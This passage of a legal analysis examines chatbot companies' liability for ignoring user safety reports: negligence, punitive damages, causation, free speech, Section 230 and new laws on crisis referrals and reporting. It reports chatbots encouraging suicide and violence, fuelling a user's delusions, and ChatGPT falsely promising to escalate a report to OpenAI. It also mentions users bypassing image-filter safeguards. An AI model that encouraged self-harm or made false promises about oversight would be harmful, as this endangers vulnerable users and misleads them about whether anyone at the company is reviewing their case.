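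Peart and colleagues cite a survey that gives some idea of what users might lose with a hard stop. The charity Mental Health UK surveyed 2,000 British adults in late 2025, and 37% said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of those users, 66% said they had found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

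A company could fairly cite the 20% figure to oppose a control that ends every conversation about suicide. Many of these people may have had no other support available at the time, since 24% of the users gave long waits for other support as a reason for using a chatbot. However, the figures are self-reported and don't show what would have happened if the chatbot had ended the conversation and offered a phone number. They also don't justify leaving the chatbot as it is. A narrower control that blocks encouragement of suicide and information about methods might preserve most of the benefit.

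Specialists also disagree about the best reply. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI in 2025, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. This disagreement helps a company justify choosing one defensible approach over another, but it doesn't excuse a chatbot reply that told a user to go ahead with something dangerous.

### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

A company may defend a refusal by pointing out that its competitors also lack the control. Industry custom is relevant because it suggests what is practical and affordable, but it does not settle whether the company was careless.

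In the leading case, two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast in March 1928 when they met a gale off New Jersey, and two barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and a careful captain who heard them would have sheltered. Neither tug had a working radio, and only one tug company on that coast supplied receivers.

Hand also wrote this 1932 opinion, which held that the tugs were unfit for the voyage. A receiver was cheap and could save a ship, and Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. He wrote that there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

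Industry custom supports the user's case for a crisis-line message, since Google and social networks already show similar messages automatically. Hard stops are much less common, which helps the company, although the Raines allege that OpenAI itself once used one. Some mental health apps for teenagers go further than ChatGPT's parental alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that a clear disclosure to one of these apps led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The developer of a general chatbot with a billion users may have good reasons not to do the same, but would have to explain them.

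What is practical also changes quickly. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. On artificial voice prompts, OpenAI's *GPT-Live* reports a self-harm safety score of 0.98 for a new model, against 0.72 for the older voice mode. OpenAI chose hard cases for both tests, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. They do suggest that a company that refused a control in 2024 because the technology was unreliable should check whether that is still true before giving the same reason in late 2026.

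### Safety logs that nobody acts on

Many chatbot companies already run software that flags dangerous conversations. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A plaintiff could extend this idea to the safety logs this software creates and argue that a company that has them must act on them.

The Hand formula gives this argument some support. The company has already paid to collect the flags, so the burden of precaution (B) includes only the cost of reviewing and responding to them, while repeated flags on one account raise the probability of harm (P) for that user. Unlike the owner of the *T.J. Hooper*, who would have had to buy a radio to receive weather warnings, a company with unread safety logs already has the warnings.

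Allan Brooks's experience shows what a check might reveal. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Adler ran the tools afterwards, so his result shows what OpenAI could have found but not what it had seen.

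Brooks also tried to report the problem to ChatGPT itself, which replied that it would escalate the conversation for review by OpenAI. Adler describes this as a false promise. A user who believes such a reply has little reason to contact the company another way. Directing users to a working report form would take very little effort, so refusing to do it would be hard to defend.

The argument is weaker if it requires a person to read every flagged conversation, because of the false alarms and the loss of privacy. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. OpenAI could argue that this proves full review is impossible, but a plaintiff would ask why one of the world's richest AI companies kept the group so small.

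A more reasonable rule would require a company to review the most serious and persistent flags, and to check an account's flags whenever someone sends a credible report about that user. Software can also respond without anyone reading the conversation, for example by showing a crisis line. The logs would then affect whether the company breached a duty it already had, without needing to create a new one.

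### From carelessness to conscious disregard

A company that carelessly refuses a safety control is liable for the harm its refusal caused. Punitive damages, which punish the defendant, require much more than carelessness. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, the plaintiff must prove "malice, oppression or fraud" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not.

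Malice includes despicable conduct that the defendant carries on with a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, even without a wish to hurt anyone. California courts consider whether the defendant knew the probable dangerous consequences of its conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. A company that should have understood a report but did not may be negligent, but it has not consciously disregarded the danger.

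Under section 3294, a corporation also pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongful conduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee. A managing agent is someone with real authority over company policy. The support specialist who rejected the hard stop Nowatzki proposed was probably not a managing agent, so that reply alone would not be enough for punitive damages, though it might be strong evidence of negligence.

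The hypothetical user hurt in March 2025 would therefore focus their case on Alex Cardinell, Nomi's chief executive. Before the injury, Guo had sent him detailed questions about the conversation, and he had said publicly that conversations with Nomis should be uncensored. The user's lawyers would still need evidence that he read the questions, understood the danger and chose to leave the chatbot unchanged. His general belief in uncensored chat would not prove he knew it was likely to get someone killed.

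### *Grimshaw* and the written refusal

The classic Californian example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles an hour. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw.

Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could leak in moderate collisions. According to the evidence, several improvements were possible, including a set of changes costing $15.30 per car that would have protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Senior managers knew about the tests and went ahead with production. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award.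 It found enough evidence that Ford had consciously disregarded public safety by weighing lives and injuries against its profits.

People often confuse *Grimshaw* with a Ford document that priced a human life at about $200,000. Ford prepared that document for federal regulators, and it concerned rollover fires in American cars generally. *Grimshaw* is also somewhat less helpful to plaintiffs today than it appears, because in 1987 California added the word "despicable" and a requirement of clear and convincing evidence to section 3294.

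Ford's problem in *Grimshaw* was its decision to leave a known and deadly danger in place when the repairs were cheap. The case therefore need not conflict with the Hand formula, which expects a careful company to compare costs with injuries. Companies still have some reason to fear that jurors will punish them for making that comparison. In a 2000 study, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to impose larger punitive awards on a car maker that had carried out a cost-benefit analysis. But a chatbot company that weighs the risk honestly, adds the crisis-line message and explains why it thinks a hard stop would hurt users has a much better record to show a jury than Ford did.

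A written refusal can therefore help either side. It proves that someone at the company considered the request, and the stated reason may show what they cared about. The email from Nomi's representative would help Glimpse AI answer a claim of conscious disregard over the hard stop, provided the company believed its own argument, but it would help less over the crisis-line message. If a senior manager had written in an internal note that the chatbot would probably encourage more suicides, but that interruptions would reduce time spent in the app, the case would be close to *Grimshaw*.

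Whether a refusal was reasonable also depends on when it was made. In the worked example, refusing the control was reasonable before any reports but careless after the first one, even though the chatbot had not changed. If senior managers keep repeating an earlier refusal as credible reports accumulate, a plaintiff can more easily argue that they accepted the risk rather than misjudged it.

Even a plaintiff who proves all this may collect little. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will satisfy the Constitution, and California courts also consider what the defendant can afford. California does not let insurers pay punitive damages, so a small developer would have to pay them itself.

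## Defences: causation, free speech and platform immunity

A person hurt after a chatbot company ignored a report can lose a lawsuit even after proving that the company knew of the danger and was careless. The company may argue that its carelessness did not cause the injury, that the First Amendment protects what the chatbot wrote, or that Section 230, which shields online services from liability for other people's content, bars the claim.

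### Whether a safety control would have helped

Even if a report proves what the company knew, it doesn't prove what would have happened had the company acted on it. OpenAI's causation defence in *Raine* relies on the crisis referrals and on ChatGPT's repeated refusals to answer many of Adam's queries about self-harm, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. If a jury decides that he would have died even with the control that OpenAI allegedly removed, the removal, however careless, did not cause his death.

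Under California's substantial factor test, the user's parents could still win if the jury found that months of conversation with the chatbot made his existing crisis worse. The chat logs are the best evidence of this, because they show what he intended before each reply and what changed afterwards.

An English criminal case shows that a judge can draw this kind of conclusion. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill, entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his Replika chatbot companion about his plan, and it had replied approvingly. Krook (2026) reports in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the sentencing judge found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But the judge was sentencing Chail and did not consider whether Replika's maker was liable.

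### When the user's own act breaks the chain

Even if the chatbot contributed to the injury, the company can argue that someone else's later act was a superseding cause. Such an act relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability, usually because nobody could reasonably have expected it.

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the California Court of Appeal held that a careless defendant is liable for a suicide only if the carelessness caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die. The court set a lower bar for liability when the defendant had intended to cause serious distress.

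Courts developed this rule largely for cases in which the defendant injured someone, such as in a road accident, and the injured person later died by suicide. It makes less sense when suicide is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. A psychiatric hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unwatched cannot usually escape liability by pointing to the suicide. A plaintiff will compare a company whose chatbot encouraged suicide to the hospital, and the company will answer that it never took the user into its care.

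An ignored report considerably helps the plaintiff prove legal cause. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes a case over a Netflix series that depicted a teenager's suicide, in which the court said California precedents required "a very high degree of foreseeability" when the alleged harm is suicide. A report like Nowatzki's comes much closer to that standard than general worries about chatbots and mental health. It does not identify the next user, but legal cause usually depends on whether the company could foresee that kind of harm, not the particular victim.

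Similar reasoning applies to crime. Under California's standard jury instruction, a criminal act is a superseding cause only if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would take advantage of the situation to commit that type of act. Fortune (2026) reports that Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting, said "OpenAI knew this would happen" because it had happened before. Her lawyers will need to show that OpenAI knew of attacks or plans similar enough to make this one foreseeable. Jane Doe has an easier task, because her report described the man who went on to threaten her.

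A company may also blame a user who deliberately got around its safeguards. In California product liability cases, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Misuse by a teenager who pretends to be writing a story does not meet that test, but misuse by someone who spends days breaking a model's safeguards with specialist tools might.

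A tester's report can weaken the defence that misuse was unforeseeable, even if ordinary users would never find the flaw by themselves. After Shane Jones told Microsoft and OpenAI how he had bypassed DALL·E 3's filters, neither company could easily call the same bypass unforeseeable. They could still argue that they needed time to fix it, or that a later user had found a different bypass. Krook proposes criminal offences for users who knowingly bypass safeguards, but a user's guilt would not by itself excuse a company that had left a known flaw unfixed.

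### Dividing the fault

An act that does not break the chain of causation can still reduce what the company pays. Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. If a user's damages are $1 million and the jury finds the user 40% at fault, the user recovers $600,000.

Some states bar recovery when the plaintiff's share of fault exceeds a threshold. A user who is 60% at fault for $1 million in damages recovers $400,000 in California but generally nothing in Florida, which since 2023 has barred most claims by people more than 50% at fault. A few states still apply contributory negligence, under which any fault by the plaintiff usually defeats a negligence claim.

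These percentages are hard to apply to suicide. Some courts assign no fault to the person who died if the defendant had a duty to protect that person from suicide, because that risk was the reason for the duty. A company that owes only a general duty of care has a better chance of reducing its share.

When a user attacks a third party, the jury may have to divide the blame between the user and the company. Suppose a California jury finds the attacker 70% at fault and the company 30%. The victim has $1 million in economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and $4 million in other losses, such as pain. The company may have to pay all the economic losses but only 30% of the rest, for a total of $2.2 million. Being liable for all the economic losses matters because the attacker probably has no money.

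Florida generally does not let a negligent defendant reduce its share of the damages by blaming someone who intentionally attacked the victim. The state changed that rule for property owners in 2023, but the change does not seem to cover chatbot companies.

### Jurors who blame the machine

Jurors may also want to blame the chatbot, which cannot be a defendant or pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied 199 Americans acting as mock jurors in November 2026 to test where that blame goes (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, 2026). Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

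Participants first divided the fault among the AI system, the company that supplied it, the person who used it and the victim. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

Among the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 36% blamed the AI system in at least one. These participants did not always transfer the AI's share to the company. Three people who gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript, for example, changed them in different ways:

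| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B divided it roughly in proportion to the fault each party already had. Participant C reduced the company's share and blamed the victim and the user much more.

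The researchers call a shift of blame to the victim or user "blame leakage". Blame leaked in 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, if the company is expected to absorb all the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee. It leaked in 27% of 95 judgments if the comparison is instead a proportional split like Participant B's. The lower figure is better evidence of a real change of mind, because a participant who merely rescales the percentages has not become harsher towards the victim.

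Nguyen and colleagues then told participants how their percentages would affect compensation. For some participants, the rules meant that a small change in fault could eliminate the victim's award or make one defendant pay for the other. Only 10 of 258 judgments under those rules crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. The researchers therefore argue that lawmakers could make careless AI companies and users each liable for the victim's full award without leading many jurors to invent fault. They acknowledge that this would not help when jurors shift blame only to the victim.

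None of the scenarios involved suicide or violence, and the victim was never the person using the AI. The participants also read short descriptions alone, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a jury would divide the fault in *Raine*. However, one participant gave an AI system 65% of the fault for deleting files and declined to blame the company separately, which suggests that a plaintiff's lawyer should explain early that the company is responsible for its model.

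An ignored report might help with that explanation. When participants thought one party had more of an obligation or ability to prevent the harm than another, they assigned that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. The study did not include a company that had received a warning, but a warning would be evidence of both the obligation and the ability to prevent harm.

### The precedents that protect publishers

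The First Amendment limits private lawsuits as well as censorship, because a court that orders someone to pay for their speech is using the state's power. Eugene Volokh's objection to Jane Doe's suit, in The Volokh Conspiracy, relies on decades of cases in which courts rejected negligence claims over media that allegedly led to violence or self-harm:

- In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the plaintiffs blamed a video game for murders by a 14-year-old player.
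- In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a 14-year-old died after imitating a dangerous practice described in a magazine.
- In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a 19-year-old shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution".

Under these cases, a plaintiff generally has to show that the words fall within a recognised exception to free speech protection. One exception is incitement, which covers words intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A chatbot company that carelessly ignores a report lacks that intent.

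Courts gave two main reasons for protecting publishers. First, publishers who feared lawsuits would remove anything that might disturb a vulnerable person, and everyone else would lose access to it. Second, the *James* court thought negligence too vague a standard for restricting speech, because jurors would have to make the comparison in the Hand formula. That comparison is also the usual way to judge a developer's refusal to add a safety control, so the constitutional objection is partly an objection to that test.

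Volokh, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson argue that the same principles should cover AI output, mainly because users have an interest in receiving it. This avoids the problem that a chatbot has no rights. In a student law review article, *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago (2026) gives the example of *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which Americans won the right to receive foreign political propaganda without having to request it. The people who wanted to read it had First Amendment rights, even though the foreign governments that sent it may have had none.

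Tone, who writes for the free speech group FIRE, applies these precedents to companies that have received reports. He argues that repeated warnings might show that harm was foreseeable and that the company had fallen short of reasonable care, but that they do not overcome the First Amendment objections to creating a duty. He relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide that described a poisonous species as safe. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

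### Why a chatbot may be different

The publishers in these cases addressed the public at large. In *McCollum*, the court noted that Osbourne had recorded the song years earlier and was not urging particular listeners to act in real time. It distinguished *Weirum* on this ground, where the California Supreme Court had rejected a First Amendment defence by a radio station whose live contest led to a death. A companion chatbot answering a user who says he wants to die is closer to the station than to the song, because it responds to one person at the moment of danger.

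Tone accepts that some claims may succeed. Courts have allowed lawsuits over a magazine's "gun for hire" advertisement and over a detailed manual for contract killers. A chatbot that coaches someone through a particular crime may similarly go beyond general information. But Tone doubts that a company with a vast number of users could know what each of them intends. This objection is weaker if a victim has named the user and described what the user is doing.

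In *Garcia*, Judge Conway left open whether the chatbot's output was speech, but she held that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, the Free Speech Center reports. The company had compared its characters to books and video games. Conway wanted it to explain the similarity and wrote that it had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", according to Courthouse News.

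A better-argued motion might therefore succeed before another judge. Character Technologies, supported by FIRE, asked for permission to appeal immediately, but the case settled before any appeals court considered the question.

Plaintiffs also answer that they object to a chatbot's design, not to any idea it expresses. Conway drew this distinction when she treated the app as a product, but Dobson Santiago finds it weak. A chatbot built to keep a lonely teenager talking through intimate, manipulative language is dangerous because of what it tells him, unlike a lawnmower that is dangerous because it lacks a blade guard.

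The Netflix case shows that courts may treat a claim about an algorithm as a claim about content. The family blamed an algorithm that allegedly targeted vulnerable children, but the court said that "without the content, there would be no claim". A company could make the same argument about almost any injury blamed on its chatbot.

Claims that a developer provided no report form, or failed to check a victim's report and suspend her stalker's account, raise little free speech difficulty. Requiring a chatbot to show a crisis-line message removes no speech, although a company could object that a court should not force it to speak. Requiring the chatbot to end conversations about suicide is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because it restricts speech because of its topic.

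Some defenders of AI companies argue that the First Amendment protects even the choice of controls. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that companies exercise editorial control when they select training data, set a model's objectives and shape its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned how social networks moderate posts. On this view, Glimpse AI's refusal to "censor" its Nomi chatbot resembles a newspaper's decision about what to print. But a newspaper editor can read an article before publishing it, and nobody at Glimpse AI chose the messages Nowatzki received. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett similarly questioned whether content generated by some algorithms reflects the human judgement that the First Amendment protects.

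The Florida State University case may produce the next important ruling. In October 2026 Joshi told the federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Some of her complaint does concern conduct, since it alleges that OpenAI rushed its releases and shortened safety testing. She also objects to what ChatGPT allegedly told the gunman, and that part of her case is harder to separate from speech.

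As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot company from an injury claim. The coordinated California cases offer many opportunities for such a ruling. In July, lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

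### Who wrote the words under Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly so that websites could moderate their users' posts without becoming liable for everything they missed. A company has to establish three things to use it:

- it provides or uses an interactive computer service, which includes most websites and apps;
- the claim rests on information that somebody else provided;
- the claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of that information.

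A chatbot company easily meets the first condition but has trouble with the second. Under the statute, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is one of its providers. When ChatGPT replies, OpenAI's own model composes the sentences. According to News4Jax (2026), Joshi's complaint already makes this argument, stressing that OpenAI created, trained and operates the model.

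OpenAI could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and responds to users' instructions. Courts protect services that offer "neutral assistance", meaning tools that work the same way for good and bad users. But a drop-down menu on a dating site only organises what a user enters, while a chatbot can respond to one sentence of despair with several paragraphs encouraging it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated poetry and polemics. His remark was not a ruling, and no appeals court appears to have settled the question.

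The Regional Court of Munich reached a similar conclusion under German law. It ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries, according to Techdirt's *liability* page. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than a list of other people's pages. The publishers had complained to Google first and had not received an adequate response.

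The free speech defence can also weaken the immunity defence, because a company that calls the chatbot's output its own editorial expression will find it harder to argue that somebody else provided the information. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and so fell outside Section 230. A company can reduce the conflict by relying, like Volokh, on its users' right to receive information.

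### *Herrick* and *Lemmon*

If Section 230 applies, even repeated notice may make no difference. In October 2016, Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend began posting fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app, that invited strangers to his home and workplace for sex. About 1,100 users allegedly responded in six months. Herrick and others reported the profiles about 100 times and received only an automated reply.

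Herrick sued Grindr for negligence and defective design, among other claims. He said the app lacked common safety features, such as software to recognise his photograph in new profiles. Judge Valerie Caproni dismissed these claims under Section 230 in *Herrick v. Grindr, LLC* (2018). On appeal, the Second Circuit agreed in *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019), a short order that does not bind later courts.

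The judges reasoned that the missing features mattered only because they would have helped Grindr block or remove the boyfriend's profiles, which is a publisher's job. The claim over Grindr's inadequate response to the complaints failed for the same reason. An appeals court had explained the policy behind this result in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), reasoning that services would have an incentive to delete whatever anyone complained about if a complaint created liability.

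Herrick's failure-to-warn claim also had a causation problem. He had closed his own Grindr account almost a year before the harassment began, so a warning when he joined in 2011 would not have stopped his former boyfriend.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) reached the opposite result. Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Many users believed that Snap, the app's maker, would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. The parents alleged that Snap knew of the danger from news articles, an online petition, earlier crashes and at least one other lawsuit, but kept the filter.

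The Ninth Circuit allowed the design claim to proceed. Snap had built the filter and the reward system itself, and it could have made them safer without changing or removing anything that users posted. The parents still had to prove that the design was careless and had caused the crash. In *A.M. v. Omegle* (2022), a federal trial court in Oregon also allowed a claim against a service that had paired a child with an adult, because the alleged defect was in the matching, which happened before they wrote anything to each other.

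A chatbot case usually resembles *Lemmon* more than *Herrick*. Nowatzki's messages came from Nomi's own system, not from another user. Like Herrick, Jane Doe describes a campaign of harassment by a former boyfriend and an ineffective response to her report, but she alleges that ChatGPT wrote the documents he circulated. Section 230 is a much better defence to claims based on the threats he wrote himself.

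Companion apps are an intermediate case when users create characters for other people to talk to. If a user is harmed by a character's introduction that another user wrote, the company can argue that the introduction is third-party content. That argument is weaker for the replies its model generates afterwards.

Plaintiffs have also won design claims against social networks. *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Best Law Firms) reports that in March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to their services, after her lawyers focused on design features to avoid Section 230. Meta then asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (*Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Law360). A chatbot company would find that argument harder to make,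 because its model generates most of what users read.

Even a company with a good Section 230 defence may now have to wait longer to benefit from it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services will face long and expensive lawsuits as a result. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects for much the same reason. The delay could help someone whose report went unanswered, because discovery may reveal what the company did with the report.

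### Disclaimers and terms of use

Companies also try to limit their liability through what they tell users. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as an embezzler. Walters sued for defamation, but Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

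The journalist had seen disclaimers that ChatGPT could be wrong, and it had first told him that it could not open the link to the lawsuit. He found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Judge Cason held that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact. She also found no negligence, no damages and no "actual malice". A public figure like Walters has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

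Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. That reasoning protects a company that knows only that its chatbot sometimes makes mistakes. It would be less persuasive if the company had received a report about a particular false accusation and the chatbot kept repeating it. Cason also held that Walters could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, so a report to the company can sometimes preserve a claim as well as support it.

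A disclaimer about accuracy is a much weaker defence when a chatbot encourages suicide, because the injury does not come from believing a false statement, and someone in crisis may not be able to treat encouragement with suspicion. Disclaimers work better against claims that the company made a false promise. In *Herrick*, Grindr had stated in its terms that it took no responsibility for monitoring users' content, which helped defeat the claim that its advertising had misled users about their safety.

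Terms that try to exclude all liability are less reliable. Under the Restatement (Third) on product liability, a seller's disclaimer does not bar an otherwise valid claim for physical injury from a new product. California courts generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. A company's failure to read several credible reports could help prove gross negligence.

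An arbitration clause may be more effective than a clause excluding liability, because it only changes who hears the claim. Nguyen and colleagues note that in October 2024 a federal court in Maryland paused a man's lawsuit against Microsoft over its Bing chatbot for arbitration. Arbitrators usually hear cases in private, so other users may never find out what earlier reports the company had received.

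## Laws that require companies to record, report or act on complaints

Unlike most of tort law, several newer laws can apply before anyone gets hurt. They require companies to show a crisis message, tell a regulator about an incident, investigate a safety complaint or take down a picture, whether or not anyone sues. But most of these laws weren't designed for ordinary support tickets.

Nowatzki lives in Minnesota and complained to Nomi in January 2025, when few of these laws applied. The table therefore assumes that a user in each law's territory sends the same complaint now. It shows what could trigger a duty and who would hear about it.

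| Law | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who receives the message or report | Can a victim sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | None stated for the referral; yearly reports from July 2027 | The user; the Office of Suicide Prevention | Yes |
| California, Adam's Law (mostly from July 2027) | Mainly operators that admit children | Offering the chatbot to children; an imminent threat of self-harm | As soon as practicable for telling a parent | The operator; sometimes a parent | A harmed child can, for some violations |
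| New York companion law | AI companion operators | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | On detection | The user | No |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services, or another authority | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the most powerful models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | A new state office | No |
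| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death | 15 days, less in some cases | A national authority | No individual right |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Makers of consumer products | A safety complaint or a serious accident | Without undue delay for accidents | The company's own register; national authorities | No individual right |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms that host users' content | A victim's request about an intimate image | 48 hours | The platform | No |
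| Australian transparency notices | Services that the regulator selects | A notice from the regulator | Set in the notice | eSafety | No |

### Crisis messages in California and New York

California now requires much of what Nowatzki asked for. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243, first child safety rules for AI chatbots*.

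Operators must therefore show users in California the crisis-line message that Nomi's support specialist declined to add. The hard stop is still optional, but an operator whose chatbot recommends suicide methods will struggle to show that it has a protocol for preventing such content.

The duty depends on what a user types in the chat, so an operator can comply without reading or answering a single complaint. The yearly reports will give the number of crisis referrals and describe the operator's protocols, but they won't cover complaints. The state will post data from the reports online. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, since a high figure could mean that an app has many distressed users or that its software shows the referral message to almost everyone.

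A ticket could still matter in a lawsuit under SB 243. Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a user who received ten messages without a referral might claim $1,000 or $10,000. A tester like Nowatzki would again have trouble showing an injury. But his ticket would help a user who got hurt later, because it would show that the operator knew its protocol was missing or had failed.

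New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Its main requirement is that companies make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including by referring users to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. Injured users cannot sue under the law, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. New Yorkers who send a company a support ticket like Nowatzki's may also want to send a copy to the attorney general.

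The two laws may also cover different chatbots. According to *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI legislation, New York's law covers systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue. Nomi seems to fit. But New York excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and OpenAI could argue that this describes ChatGPT. California excludes only bots used solely for such purposes, which would be hard to claim about ChatGPT.

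### A reporting channel under Adam's Law

California's newest chatbot law, SB 1119, deals with reports more directly. The Legislature passed it with only four votes against, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, and named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must provide a public mechanism through which outsiders, such as parents and researchers, can report a child safety incident, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

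However, the law does not expressly require anyone to read the reports or answer them within a set time. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over violations of several other duties, including the crisis protocol, but not over a missing or neglected reporting mechanism. Public prosecutors can enforce the reporting requirement, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. An operator that built the mechanism but never opened the messages might argue that it had complied, though an injured child's lawyers could still use the messages it received in a negligence suit.

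Glimpse AI could avoid the reporting mechanism by keeping children out of Nomi. To do so, it would have to determine users' ages by the methods the law prescribes, which rely on age data from a device's operating system or an app store. An operator that does not determine ages must apply many of the law's protections to all users.

An operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and cannot delete the child's account in that time. Often the operator will learn of a death only when a relative writes to it. It may argue that an unverified letter gave it only suspicion, not knowledge, but deleting the conversations after receiving it would look very bad to a jury.

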